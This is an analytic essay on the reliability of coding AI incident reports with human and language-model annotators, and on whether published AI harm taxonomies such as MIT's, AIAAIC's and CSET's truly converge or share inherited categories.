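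The two coders resolved their disagreements by discussion, so the published labels may be better than those either coder assigned alone. Only a second pair of coders could show whether discussion leads to the same labels each time.

### A model compared with two people

The validation in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* is the most informative of the four because it compares a model with two human annotators who did not see its labels or each other's. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, labeled 6,893 records, and the annotators then labeled 300 of them using the same prompt.

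| Pair | Labels in common | Distinct labels from either | Records with identical labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 931 | 1,417 | 81 (27%) | 0.76 |
| Model and first annotator | 941 | 1,242 | 145 (48%) | 0.84 |
| Model and second annotator | 1,059 | 1,306 | 165 (55%) | 0.88 |

The kappa of 0.76 measures agreement on individual decisions, while the 27 percent figure counts only records on which the annotators' labels were identical. The kappa treats each of the 32 response types as a separate yes-or-no question about each record, which makes 9,600 decisions. The annotators differed on 486 of them, or 5 percent, but these differences are spread over 219 records, so nearly three records in four have at least one.

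The table also shows how many labels each coder gave, because any two coders' totals add up to the number of labels they share plus the number of distinct labels between them. The first annotator gave 1,083 labels, the second 1,265 and the model 1,100. If each annotator had coded the whole corpus at that rate, the second would have reported 17 percent more responses than the first, a larger gap than a reader would expect from the kappa alone.

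The same arithmetic shows that the model gave at least 900 of the 931 labels that both annotators chose, and that at most 31 of its 1,100 labels were ones neither annotator chose. The model seems to have given mostly the obvious labels, and a coder who does that will match two people with different habits better than they match each other. The researchers also revised the prompt until they agreed with the model's classifications. If the annotators came from the same team, that revision may explain part of the match.

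The test also leaves out the step of extracting actions from the news articles. The annotators and the model all worked from a list that GPT-5-mini had made for each article, with entries such as "YouTube removed more than 50 user channels". People who read the articles themselves might have found other actions. The researchers checked the extraction separately by having Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company, compare 375 extracted statements with the articles. It judged 325 (87 percent) faithful. Most of the others were missing a hedge or an attribution, which can make an allegation read as fact.

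The researchers' sampling method probably makes the model look better at labeling rare response types than it is. They included at least ten records that the model had labeled with each type, or all of them if there were fewer than ten. If the model had found eight cases of a rare type and missed eight more, all eight cases it found would be in the sample, but the other 292 records would contain, on average, only 0.3 of the eight it missed.

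These results suggest that a model's coding should be called "expert-level" only if the model agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with one another. The pilot study for MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which used eight models and two expert reviewers, allows this comparison. But some of the lead of the best of eight models will be luck, so its agreement with the reviewers should be measured again on incidents that weren't used to choose it.

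### Models compared with each other

Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code all 9,001 incidents and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 to code a fixed tenth of them. They repeated the comparison in three runs:

| Label | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Who provided the AI system | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Who was harmed | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system's output, its use, or society) | 0.73 | 0.80 |
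| Who deployed the AI system | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Kappa barely differed between runs for risk type but varied by 0.18 for deployers. The sample was fixed, so the likely cause is randomness in the models. A team that ran the comparison only once could have published a kappa of 0.66 or 0.84 in good faith. The ranges don't show how often either model repeated its own label, which would directly test how stable a language model is as a coder.

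The weakest label helps determine which incidents the study compares with company filings. An incident is included only if the coder names a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as provider or deployer, and only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents meet that condition. When a coder misses a deployer, the incident can drop out of the comparison.

The researchers resolved disagreements between the two models by hand. But Sonnet coded only a tenth of the incidents, so the published labels for the rest come from Opus alone.

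Both coders are Anthropic Claude models, and so is Claude Fable 5.1, which the team used for another check. In that check, Opus and Fable judged whether the matched passages in company filings described the harm in 94 incidents. Each found that they did in 89, and the two disagreed on only two incidents when deciding between match and mismatch. The paper calls them independent coders, and they did work separately, but models from one developer may have learned from much of the same material and could misread a report in the same way.

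Suppose two models each label 85 of 100 incidents correctly. They agree on 70 if their mistakes fall on different incidents, and on all 100 if they make the same mistakes. High agreement between related models can therefore mean that both are accurate or that they share the same errors. The comparison with a human coder, at 0.92, is better evidence for the coding by Allmendinger and colleagues, though it covers only 100 incidents and one person.

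Using models from different developers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Lambros and Wilson sorted incidents into 20 weaknesses by taking a vote among Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, which come from three companies. For two of the weaknesses, 93 percent of the incidents assigned to each belonged there. The worst result was 13 percent, for attacks on the databases where AI applications look up text by meaning.

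Another group at OWASP had already collected and labeled 46 incidents involving AI agents. When the project reclassified them using the list of 20, it reproduced only 26 percent of the earlier labels. The sample is small, but this is one of the few comparisons of labels from two separate projects.

Almost all the incidents in this corpus come from databases of software vulnerabilities, whose entries read like engineering notes. Only 342 come from the AIAAIC Repository, and these are much more like the reports that people sort with harm taxonomies. The classifier may well do worse on them, but nobody knows, because all 323 separate hand checks of its precision used entries from the vulnerability databases. For the AIAAIC texts, the statistical model that corrects the counts starts from an assumed precision of 50 percent.

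### What makes coders disagree

Some reports contain too little detail to categorise. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents involving children, the coders could not assign any category for the harm to the child. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rule, a coder must write "unknown" if no passage supports a label. Of the 3,828 incidents that they class as malicious use, 1,706 have no named company or other organisation behind the AI system. The rule is sensible, but two coders who both write "unknown" count as agreeing even though neither knows the answer, so high agreement can overstate how much the coders know.

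Other reports describe several harms at once. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* works through three cases:

- Students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images of classmates. The coders chose harm to dignity and identity, because the harm lay in how others saw the girls.
- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. They chose physical harm.
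- A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They chose harm to autonomy, because there was no injury.

Each choice follows a stated reason, but a second coder could have chosen psychological harm in all three cases. Because the codebook allows only one category per case, none of them counts towards the psychological total, although few people would deny that the victims suffered such harm. Letting coders choose several categories solves that problem, but they must then agree on when to stop adding them. Differences over when to stop led the second annotator of the incident responses to assign 182 more labels than the first.

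Mengesha and colleagues avoid long lists of categories by asking one question at a time. A language model sorts database entries into full matches, partial matches and the rest. If the question is about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, an adult's suicide and a teenager's attempt are both partial matches. When partial matches far outnumber full ones, the team takes this as a hint that the question may be too narrow. Choosing among these three options is simpler than choosing among 24 risk types, but coders can still disagree about what counts as a chatbot's help. The team compared the model with human raters on only two questions, too few to show how well it would do on others.

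Causes and roles are harder to code than outcomes because reporters often don't know them. A headline may name the person who was hurt, but the coder has to infer why the system failed. This fits the lower alpha for failure modes in the children's study (0.67 versus 0.73), although with 150 incidents the gap could be due to chance. It also fits the unstable results for deployers. When hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them other people's Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Under the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues, which follows the EU AI Act, only Meta is a deployer.

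Categories can also overlap by design. Two of OWASP's weaknesses are exposing an application's hidden instructions and overriding them. Attackers often expose the instructions so that they can override them, and only 31 percent of the incidents that the models' vote placed under exposure belonged there. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the 20 categories because it is misleading, was made as a weapon, and works through images. A better model would not fix this overlap, since all three categories are correct. Lambros and Wilson report that their human reviewer also found these categories hard to separate.

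### How far rules help

A codebook can require coders to choose one category when several fit. Allmendinger and colleagues list six tie-breaking rules to apply in order, the last of which covers fabricated political media. Coders choose large-scale disinformation, a form of malicious use, if a campaign, a state or a named political group produced or spread the fake. They choose false information, which belongs under misinformation, if it is a single fake and nobody has identified who was behind it.

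Coders who follow this rule will agree on the category of a fabricated election video more often than coders without it. But the rule makes the category depend on what journalists have found out. The same video would move from misinformation to malicious use once a reporter traced it to a party, so a year of good investigative reporting could look like a rise in malicious use.

The order of the rules also causes trouble. The first rule assigns fabricated content to malicious use if a person weaponised it. A coder may stop there, or may read all six rules and follow the sixth because it is more specific. Two Claude models might resolve this conflict the same way every time, in which case it would not show up in their kappa.

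*When AI Fails, What's Next?* has a similar conflict. One of its rules puts a regulator's fine under legal and regulatory action and reserves financial remedies for compensation and settlements, but its first worked example, a $10 million fine from a data protection authority, receives both labels. This did not lower the measured agreement, because the annotators and the model saw only the names of the 32 types, not the rules. The kappa of 0.76 therefore shows that people understand the names in much the same way, but it does not measure whether they would apply the definitions consistently.

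### Averages hide the worst categories

The two annotators' kappa averaged 0.74 (unweighted) over all 32 response types. The lowest was 0.17, for "Conflict of Interest Protections", which is barely better than chance. Excluding that type would raise the average only to 0.76, so anyone counting conflict-of-interest measures would need that type's own kappa to judge how reliable the count is.

A single agreement figure can also cover categories that the sample never tested. Five of the 11 categories for harm to a child have fewer than ten incidents each in the full corpus, and 26 in total. A random sample of 150 would contain about three of them. The alpha of 0.73 therefore mainly reflects agreement on the few large categories, and it would hardly change if the coders disagreed about every reputational or financial harm.

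The obvious remedy is to report a figure for every category, along with the number of cases behind it. Lambros and Wilson do this and put the precision for one rare weakness at 33 percent. That estimate rests on a single checked incident, and the range around it runs from 3 to 78 percent, so nobody knows how well the models recognise this weakness. For a rare harm, researchers should deliberately sample extra cases, including reports that the model rejected but that contain related words. Without those reports, they could find the model's false alarms but not the cases it missed.

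### When people see the model's answer first

Many teams show people the model's label and ask whether it is right, because checking a label is quicker than choosing one. Rowe and colleagues did this with their Reddit posts. However, a plausible label can sway the person checking it.

The OWASP data give a rare view of how large this effect could be. One reviewer, Lambros, labeled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then looked at the three models' votes and chose a final label. His first label differed from the models' consensus for about 900 incidents (75 percent), and his final label differed for 553. He therefore replaced his own label with the models' for at least roughly 350 incidents.

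Some of those changes were surely corrections. With 20 categories, a reviewer can overlook one that fits better, and seeing the votes would have reminded him of it. In other cases, he may have deferred to the three models because they agreed. The data can't separate the two, because no second person labeled the incidents. If the project had published only the final labels, readers would have seen the models and the reviewer agree on 54 percent of incidents instead of 25 percent.

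The final labels also serve as the answer key for the rest of the analysis. The order of the 20 weaknesses by number of incidents correlates at 0.918 with the order in that key, which Lambros and Wilson take as a sign that the ranking is sound. But the key includes the hundreds of labels that the reviewer changed to match the models, so it is not fully independent of what it is supposed to test. Lambros and Wilson name the single reviewer as the central limitation of their work. They have published all three labels for each incident, so others can redo the calculation.

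Their account doesn't make clear whether the models' consensus could place an incident outside the list, which affects how bad the 75 percent is. It describes 2,394 incidents that the consensus placed there, but elsewhere it describes a base classifier that never used that option. About 38 percent of the reviewed incidents belonged outside the list. If the consensus could not reject an incident, it was wrong on all of those, and much of the disagreement would come from the missing option rather than from a different understanding of the categories.

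Researchers could measure how much reviewers defer to the model by showing them its real label for most incidents and a deliberately wrong but plausible one for, say, 100 others. If reviewers accept only five of the wrong labels, their approval of the real ones is good evidence that those are correct, but if they accept 40, it is weak evidence. Having two people label the incidents blind, as in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, avoids the problem but takes more work.

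### Would two teams name the same categories?

All these tests start from a finished list of categories, but a topic model produces groups that someone still has to name. No one appears to have given two separate teams the same topic-model output from AI incident reports and compared the taxonomies they produced.

The closest evidence from another field is a test by Ying and colleagues, in which researchers and their assistants sometimes gave the same topic quite different names. The test is an imperfect guide because the assistants had less information than the researchers and the topics were unusually clear. It also covered only naming, whereas two full teams would also have to decide which groups to merge, split or discard.

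*When AI Fails, What's Next?* shows how much can depend on such decisions. GPT-5-mini read the extracted actions in batches of 2,000 incidents and drafted a taxonomy for each batch. The researchers compared the drafts by hand with an existing MIT list of 23 ways to reduce AI risk and grouped everything that didn't match into nine new types. They report that the new types account for 40 percent of all labels across the three collections, which makes the MIT list look badly incomplete.

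A second team with the same drafts could have reached a different share of new types without either team making a mistake. The most common new type is "Incident Investigation", with 2,250 of the 23,994 labels. The researchers describe it as a finer division of two types already in the MIT list, one for responding to incidents and one for testing and auditing. If another team had kept investigations under those two types, the share of new types would have fallen to between 31 and 34 percent, depending on how many records already carried the older label. The researchers checked their list against 50 further articles and found that it covered the responses in them, but a different list might have covered them equally well.

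Starting from an existing list probably makes different teams' categories more similar. The categories for harm to children also came largely from earlier taxonomies, and the coders' own reading mainly added finer types such as sexualisation and compulsive use. Two teams that began this way would share many categories before reading any reports. Their agreement would come partly from the earlier taxonomies, so it would be weak evidence that the incidents themselves fall into those groups.

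Two teams can give different names to the same group of incidents, or the same name to different groups, so a proper test would compare the incidents in each category. Each team would define its categories, and new coders would use both lists to sort the same reports. Suppose one team has a category called "impersonation" and the other has one called "online fraud". Of 100 reports, the coders put 40 in each category, with only 25 reports in both. The published counts would match, even though 15 of the 40 incidents in each category would be missing from the other.

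The coders' own disagreements would affect such a comparison, so it needs a baseline in which two coders sort the reports with the same list. If they also share only about 25 of 40 incidents when both use the "impersonation" definition, ordinary coding error could explain the whole gap between the teams' categories. If they share 38, most of the gap comes from how the two teams interpreted the group.

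## Do published harm taxonomies converge?

Dozens of teams have published taxonomies of AI harm or risk. If AI harms fall into natural groups, these lists should have much in common. Researchers usually check this with a crosswalk, a table that maps one taxonomy's categories onto another's.

### Ten themes in nine taxonomies

The crosswalk below includes five taxonomies from earlier sections: CSET's framework, the MIT AI Risk Repository, the OECD's news clusters, the Fordham themes and the Reddit taxonomy. The other four are new or have come up only in passing:

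- Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed the literature on language models and sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction and the effects of automation. In 2023 they published another list for generative AI in general.
- Shelby and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers on algorithmic systems. Their five main categories are representational harms (such as stereotypes), allocative harms (such as a refused loan), worse service for some groups, interpersonal harms, and harms to society.
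- Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, set out a taxonomy for the AIAAIC Repository with nine harm types and 69 specific harms. More than 25 volunteers took part in the project, which drew on earlier taxonomies, human-rights charters and the repository's own cases.
- For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University coded 499 incidents involving generative AI. Their taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

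The marks in the crosswalk mean:

- T: the theme has a top-level category.
- S: the theme is a subcategory or part of a broader category.
- ~: a technology or news subject covers part of the theme.
- –: the theme is absent.
- ?: the theme is not among the five clusters, out of 14, that the OECD names in its summary.
- An asterisk marks a placement that another analyst could reasonably dispute.

| Theme | Weidinger | Shelby | CSET | AIAAIC | MIT | Li | OECD | Fordham | Reddit |
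|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | T | T* | S | S | T | T* | ? | T | T |
| Privacy | T* | S | S | S | T | T | T | ~ | T |
| False or misleading information | T | S | S* | S* | T | T | ~ | ~ | T |
| Fraud and scams | S | –* | S* | S* | S | S* | ? | – | T |
| Cyberattacks | S | – | – | –* | S | S* | T | – | T |
| Physical injury | S* | S* | S | T | –* | T | ? | ~ | S* |
| Psychological harm | S* | S | S* | T | S* | T | ? | – | T |
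| Lost jobs or income | S | S | S* | S | S | S* | ? | – | S |
| Damage to politics | S* | S | S | T | S* | T | ? | – | S |
| Environmental damage | S | S | S | T | S | T | ? | – | – |

The four ~ marks are also judgement calls. Counting these and the asterisks, 26 of the 83 cells without a question mark, or nearly a third, are disputable placements.

Some of these disputes are about whether a theme is a top-level category or a subcategory. Weidinger and colleagues' area for information hazards is mostly about private data, so it counts here as a top-level category for privacy. But Li and colleagues point out that in Weidinger's 2023 list a privacy violation is one specific harm, which would make it a subcategory. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes CSET's framework as having only two top-level categories, tangible and intangible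 harm. All the CSET themes are therefore subcategories here, but an analyst who ignored that first division would mark them as top-level.

Taxonomies also differ in how broad their categories are. A category for financial loss, such as CSET's, could include a scam victim's lost savings and a laid-off worker's lost wages without naming either. Three of Shelby and colleagues' five categories concern unequal treatment, although none has "discrimination" in its name. The MIT list has no type for physical injury, so a fatal crash would go under system failures, and an attack with an AI-designed weapon would go under malicious use.

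Discrimination is the only theme shared by all eight taxonomies other than the OECD's. Privacy, false information, psychological harm, lost jobs and damage to politics each appear in seven of the eight, all but the Fordham themes. Cyberattacks are the least common theme, appearing in only four. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the themes missing from their Reddit taxonomy, including environmental damage, but too few to form a category.

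The taxonomies differ more in which themes have their own category. None has a top-level category for lost jobs, and only the AIAAIC and Li taxonomies have one for environmental damage. A chart of the OECD's clusters shows how coverage of privacy changes, but a chart of the AIAAIC's nine harm types would not, because privacy is one of the 69 specific harms below that level.

Abercrombie and colleagues published their own crosswalk, which uses ticks to show whether each of eight other taxonomies addresses the nine harm types in their AIAAIC taxonomy. Psychological harm has seven ticks out of eight, as does political and economic harm. Loss of autonomy, reputational harm and environmental harm have three each. Because the rows are the AIAAIC's own harm types, the AIAAIC column is full by design, and harms found only in other taxonomies have no row.

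Some of the crosswalk's entries are also questionable. The OECD has no tick for environmental harm, yet its definition of an incident, as quoted in *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, includes harm to "property, communities or the environment". CSET has no tick for psychological harm, even though its annotators disagreed about whether a bald referee had suffered emotional distress. Filling in a crosswalk is a coding task too, but Abercrombie and colleagues give no agreement figure for it, as they do for the annotation of incidents.

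### Where deepfakes belong

Even lists with similar headings can sort the same incidents differently, and deepfakes are the clearest case. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) has a group for "synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud". The roundup for the following three months has a group in which the AI Incident Database (2026) combines "non-fraud synthetic-media misuse" with privacy, identity and reputation. Its editors therefore separate deepfakes by motive. Other teams use different criteria:

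| Taxonomy | What decides the category | Investment scam with a fake celebrity | Sexual image of a classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The injury to the victim | Financial and business | Psychological |
| MIT | How the harm came about | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| Reddit | Partly the content, partly the loss | Financial harm and scams | Misleading content |
| AI Incident Database roundups | Whether fraud was the motive | Synthetic-media scams | Probably privacy, identity and reputation |
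| Fordham (NMF) | The words in the report | Deepfakes | Deepfakes |

Li and colleagues found that deepfakes accounted for most incidents of malicious use in four of their 12 harm categories. They put fake statements by politicians under political and economic harm, pornography under psychological harm, scams and extortion under financial harm, and impersonation under autonomy. The impersonation cases included some in which companies lost money to fraudsters who had cloned an executive's voice. Coders could choose two harms per incident, so some of these cases may also count as financial harm.

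At least eight of the nine taxonomies have no top-level category for sexual abuse. The OECD's may have one, but its summary does not list all of its clusters. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how common such abuse is. In the Reddit taxonomy, deepfakes are the largest subcategory of misleading content, and most of the deepfake posts are about intimate images made without consent. A legislator who saw only the total for misleading content would probably think of propaganda. But these intimate images harm the victim even when viewers know they are fake, as they often do.

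Categories with similar names can also hold different incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues define autonomy harm as losing the ability to make decisions or to control one's identity or output, so it includes impersonation. The MIT category for overreliance and loss of human agency covers people who trust AI systems too much or let the systems decide for them. Li and colleagues used Abercrombie's definition and found that autonomy harm was the most common harm in their incidents. Rao and colleagues put only 2 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database in the MIT category. Part of the gap arises because Li's incidents involve only generative AI, but a crosswalk that matched the two categories by name would still be badly wrong.

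Li and colleagues count it as a shared finding that autonomy was also the most common harm in another study, of 639 incidents. But most incidents in that study harmed the person using the system, whereas nearly all the autonomy harms in Li's study fell on someone else. Li and colleagues argue that generative AI causes harm in different ways from traditional AI, which may explain the difference. The two teams may also have meant different things by autonomy.

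### Harms, risks, causes and technologies

Many of these conflicts arise because the teams sort different things. Abercrombie and colleagues sort harms and deliberately leave out causes and risks, so that their categories apply to any technology. Weidinger's team and the MIT team sort risks, which include events that may never happen. Others sort by cause. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, as Golpayegani and colleagues describe it, groups risks by where they originate, such as in the training data or the system's output. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) derives a taxonomy from 202 privacy and ethical incidents and arranges them by the stage of the AI system's life when they occur.

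Malicious use, for example, is a top-level category in both Weidinger's list and the MIT list, although it describes how a harm came about rather than the harm itself. As a result, the MIT list would put savings lost to a scammer and savings lost to a chatbot's bad financial advice in different domains. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by coding failures separately from harms. They recorded malicious use as a cause in 198 of their 499 incidents, and it was the most common cause in four harm categories. No crosswalk can convert their harm counts into MIT counts, because the total for psychological harm does not show how much of it was intentional.

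Topic models create another mismatch. They group reports by vocabulary, so they pick out the technology much more easily than the harm. Nearly every report on facial recognition contains the words "facial" and "recognition", but one may say that police arrested the wrong man and another that a company copied photographs without permission.

The Fordham paper happens to sort the same 3,494 records in both ways. The first half of this table shows the paper's harm categories, and the second half shows the six largest of the 25 topics from its BERTopic variant:

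| Harm category | Records | Topic | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety and reliability | 1,017 | Facial recognition | 362 |
| Physical and psychological harm | 721 | Facebook and social media | 324 |
| Privacy and data protection | 534 | AI bias | 255 |
| Discrimination and bias | 456 | Machine-learning research | 206 |
| Misinformation and manipulation | 398 | ChatGPT | 200 |
| Other | 368 | Self-driving cars and Tesla | 198 |

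Bias is the only subject in both halves, and its two counts differ widely. Only three of the ten largest topics name a harm or a threatened group: bias, deepfake pornography and child safety. The rest are technologies, companies or news subjects, including voice assistants and the US government's use of AI.

Such topics cut across harm types. The topic on facial recognition could contain wrongful arrests, mass surveillance and software that makes more errors on darker-skinned women. AIAAIC coders would put most of these under human rights, but a data protection authority, a police complaints body and an equality commission would each need a different part of the topic. Someone studying discrimination would need parts of the facial recognition and bias topics, as well as records on hiring and lending from elsewhere.

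A topic on self-driving cars is still useful to a road-safety regulator. But listing it alongside discrimination and comparing the two counts is misleading, because one incident can belong to both. The five clusters the OECD names have this problem. Synthetic media is a technology, child safety concerns a group of victims, a cyberattack is a method, and privacy is something people can lose. Health could refer to either an injury or a sector of the economy.

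The remedy is to keep separate fields, as the OECD does for individual entries in AIM. An October 2026 entry about AI systems that found serious flaws in the programming language PHP lists digital security among the industries, government as the affected stakeholder and public interest as the harm. An analyst can then count all harms to the public interest, all incidents in digital security, or the overlap between them. A crosswalk should compare only fields of the same kind, so the Fordham themes should be compared with other lists of technologies. Their blank cells in the table above don't show that the harms are missing from the records.

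### How much of the agreement is independent

Agreement between taxonomies is good evidence only if the teams reached it separately. In the crosswalk, Li and colleagues' column resembles the AIAAIC's because much of it comes from there. Li and colleagues began with a combined list from two earlier taxonomies and revised it as they read incidents. All 12 of their categories come from earlier work:

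- Nine come from Abercrombie and colleagues: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.
- Two come from Weidinger's 2023 list: misinformation, and representation and toxicity.
- One, privacy and security, comes from Lee and colleagues, who had derived a taxonomy of privacy risks from 321 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository.

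The 499 incidents added only one new harm to the list, which Li and colleagues call "overburdening ecosystems". For example, some magazines stopped accepting submissions because machine-written stories had overwhelmed their editors.

This borrowing makes several rows of the crosswalk weaker evidence of convergence. Physical injury, damage to politics and environmental damage each have a top-level category in two taxonomies, the AIAAIC's and Li's. But Li and colleagues took these categories from the AIAAIC, so the overlap doesn't show that two teams independently chose them.

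#### The MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository depends on earlier work by design, because Slattery and colleagues extract its risks from published frameworks. They classify each risk using two taxonomies. The first sorts risks by cause, based on whether a person or an AI system brought the risk about, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The second sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 types, and is the one other researchers use to sort incidents.

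The repository drew on 56 taxonomies when Allaham and colleagues used it to study news coverage, and Golpayegani and colleagues put the number at 74 in 2026. Its list of types grew only from 23 to 24. This is probably to some extent because new frameworks keep naming the same risks, which would support the view that the categories are natural. But the MIT team also sorts new risks into existing domains, and broad domains can accommodate almost anything. New frameworks may also repeat older ones.

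Rao and colleagues report each domain's share of the individual risks, such as 18 percent for socioeconomic and environmental harm, but these figures don't show how many frameworks mention each domain. A framework that lists 30 privacy risks adds 30 times as much to the privacy count as one that treats privacy as a single risk. Copied risks are also counted each time they appear. If ten of the 74 frameworks had each copied Weidinger's 21 risks, 210 of the repository's 1,725 entries, or 12 percent, would come from one literature review.

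The domains also look inherited from Weidinger's six areas. Rowe and colleagues list the seven domains, and the first six match Weidinger's areas in the same order: discrimination, private information, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and the effects on jobs and society. Only the seventh, on the safety and failures of AI systems, has no counterpart. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so agreement between these two columns of the crosswalk should count as only weak evidence of convergence.

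#### Shared sources, people and models

Other taxonomies have less visible links. Li and colleagues summarise how 14 teams built theirs. Eight relied at least partly on a literature review, so they may have read many of the same papers. Five used incidents: four took them from the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, and the fifth used both, along with the OECD's monitor. Some people have also worked on several taxonomies. Golpayegani and Pandit, for example, published their own vocabulary of AI risks and helped create the AIAAIC taxonomy.

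The Reddit taxonomy seems more independent, since it comes from a different kind of text. But Gemini, the language model that derived the categories, may have learned published taxonomies in training. Weidinger's list and the MIT repository had been public for years by then, and a model that had picked up the general way researchers divide up AI harm could reproduce that division from almost any collection of complaints. Nobody has tested whether this affected the result. One Reddit category, "Platform Governance, Moderation Overreach, and Redress Deficits", sounds more like a policy paper than a forum post, but this is weak evidence, since a model might choose such wording for a category that it really had found in the posts.

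Older categories could also have entered the taxonomy through the codebook for the six features of each post. Rowe and colleagues based this codebook partly on earlier categorisations of AI harm, including those of the AI Incident Database and the OECD. The model used the resulting codes when it wrote the summaries from which it later derived the categories. The summaries were therefore not free of earlier categories, although Rowe and colleagues describe their taxonomy as entirely bottom-up.

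The best evidence of convergence may come from a harm that the older lists missed. Li and colleagues added overburdening ecosystems after reading incident reports. The Reddit taxonomy has a subcategory for "Unlabelled AI Content Flooding and Slop", which describes a similar problem from the point of view of forum users. The match is loose, since Li's category is about editors' workload and the Reddit one is about the content itself. Li's paper could also have been in Gemini's training data. Still, the two teams worked with different texts and neither could have taken the problem from Weidinger's list, so this match is stronger evidence than another agreement on privacy.

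### Why inherited categories can still be right

Teams may copy categories such as privacy and discrimination from older lists because those categories work. Inherited categories have also been tested against incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues tested their taxonomy in nine rounds, with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and changed definitions when annotators disagreed. Li and colleagues left harms out of their published taxonomy if none of the 499 incidents fitted them. If the older lists had been badly incomplete, Li and colleagues should have had to add more than one harm to cover the incidents.

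This reply is right about validity, since a category's origin doesn't settle whether it describes a real group of harms. But it doesn't support the argument from agreement. If four teams use a category because they all took it from a fifth, their agreement reflects only one team's judgement, and all five repeat any mistake in it. Li's test was also fairly easy to pass. An inherited harm needed only one matching incident to be kept, and coders who start with a long list of harms are more likely to fit an incident to one of them than to add a new harm.

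Copying also has a practical benefit. Lawmakers who want to compare counts from two databases need both to use the same categories, even if those categories are partly arbitrary. Golpayegani and colleagues are working towards this by adding their vocabulary to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared set of machine-readable terms, after a community group agreed on the definitions. If databases adopt such terms, their taxonomies will converge and their counts will become easier to compare. But they will converge because people agreed on the terms, so nobody should cite the convergence as proof that AI harms fall naturally into those groups.

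### What a fair test would need

A fair test of convergence would have separate teams derive categories from the same reports without seeing each other's lists:

1. Choose one corpus, with a single text per incident, and remove all existing labels. For AIM this includes the subject tags, which could lead every team to a category for facial recognition.
2. Tell all teams to sort the same thing, such as the injury to the victim, and give them a rough number of categories. Otherwise one team may list technologies and another may list causes.
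3. Recruit teams that have not worked on earlier taxonomies, ideally from different professions and countries. No team will be completely ignorant of them, so each should write down the categories it expects before it reads any reports.
4. If a language model derives categories, run it once with the same instructions but no reports. Categories that appear in that run probably come from its training or the prompt, and finding them again in the reports adds little evidence.
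5. Give every team's finished list to new coders, who sort a fresh sample of incidents. Two coders should use each list separately, to show how much of any difference is ordinary coding error.
6. Compare the resulting groups of incidents with a measure that corrects for chance, such as the adjusted Rand index.

The third step makes it possible to judge how strong the evidence from each match is. If every team expected a privacy category and ended up with one, the category may not have come from the reports. If several teams added a category that no team had expected, that would be much stronger evidence that it came from the reports.

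The adjusted Rand index requires one main category per incident, and it also gives a lower score to lists that differ only in detail. Suppose 200 incidents consist of 100 deepfakes and 100 false statements by chatbots. One team has a category for each. Another team also puts the false statements in one category but divides the deepfakes equally among financial, political, psychological and autonomy harm. The lists don't contradict each other, because each of the second team's categories fits inside one of the first team's, but the adjusted Rand index is only 0.62.

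Now suppose one team splits the 200 incidents in half by type of victim, another splits them in half by type of technology, and each victim category contains 50 incidents from each technology category. The index is then about zero, because knowing an incident's category in one list doesn't help predict its category in the other.

Researchers should therefore publish the full table of how many incidents each pair of categories shares. In the first case, the table would show that merging four categories makes the lists identical. In the second, merging categories would not make the lists match, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count by victim or by technology.
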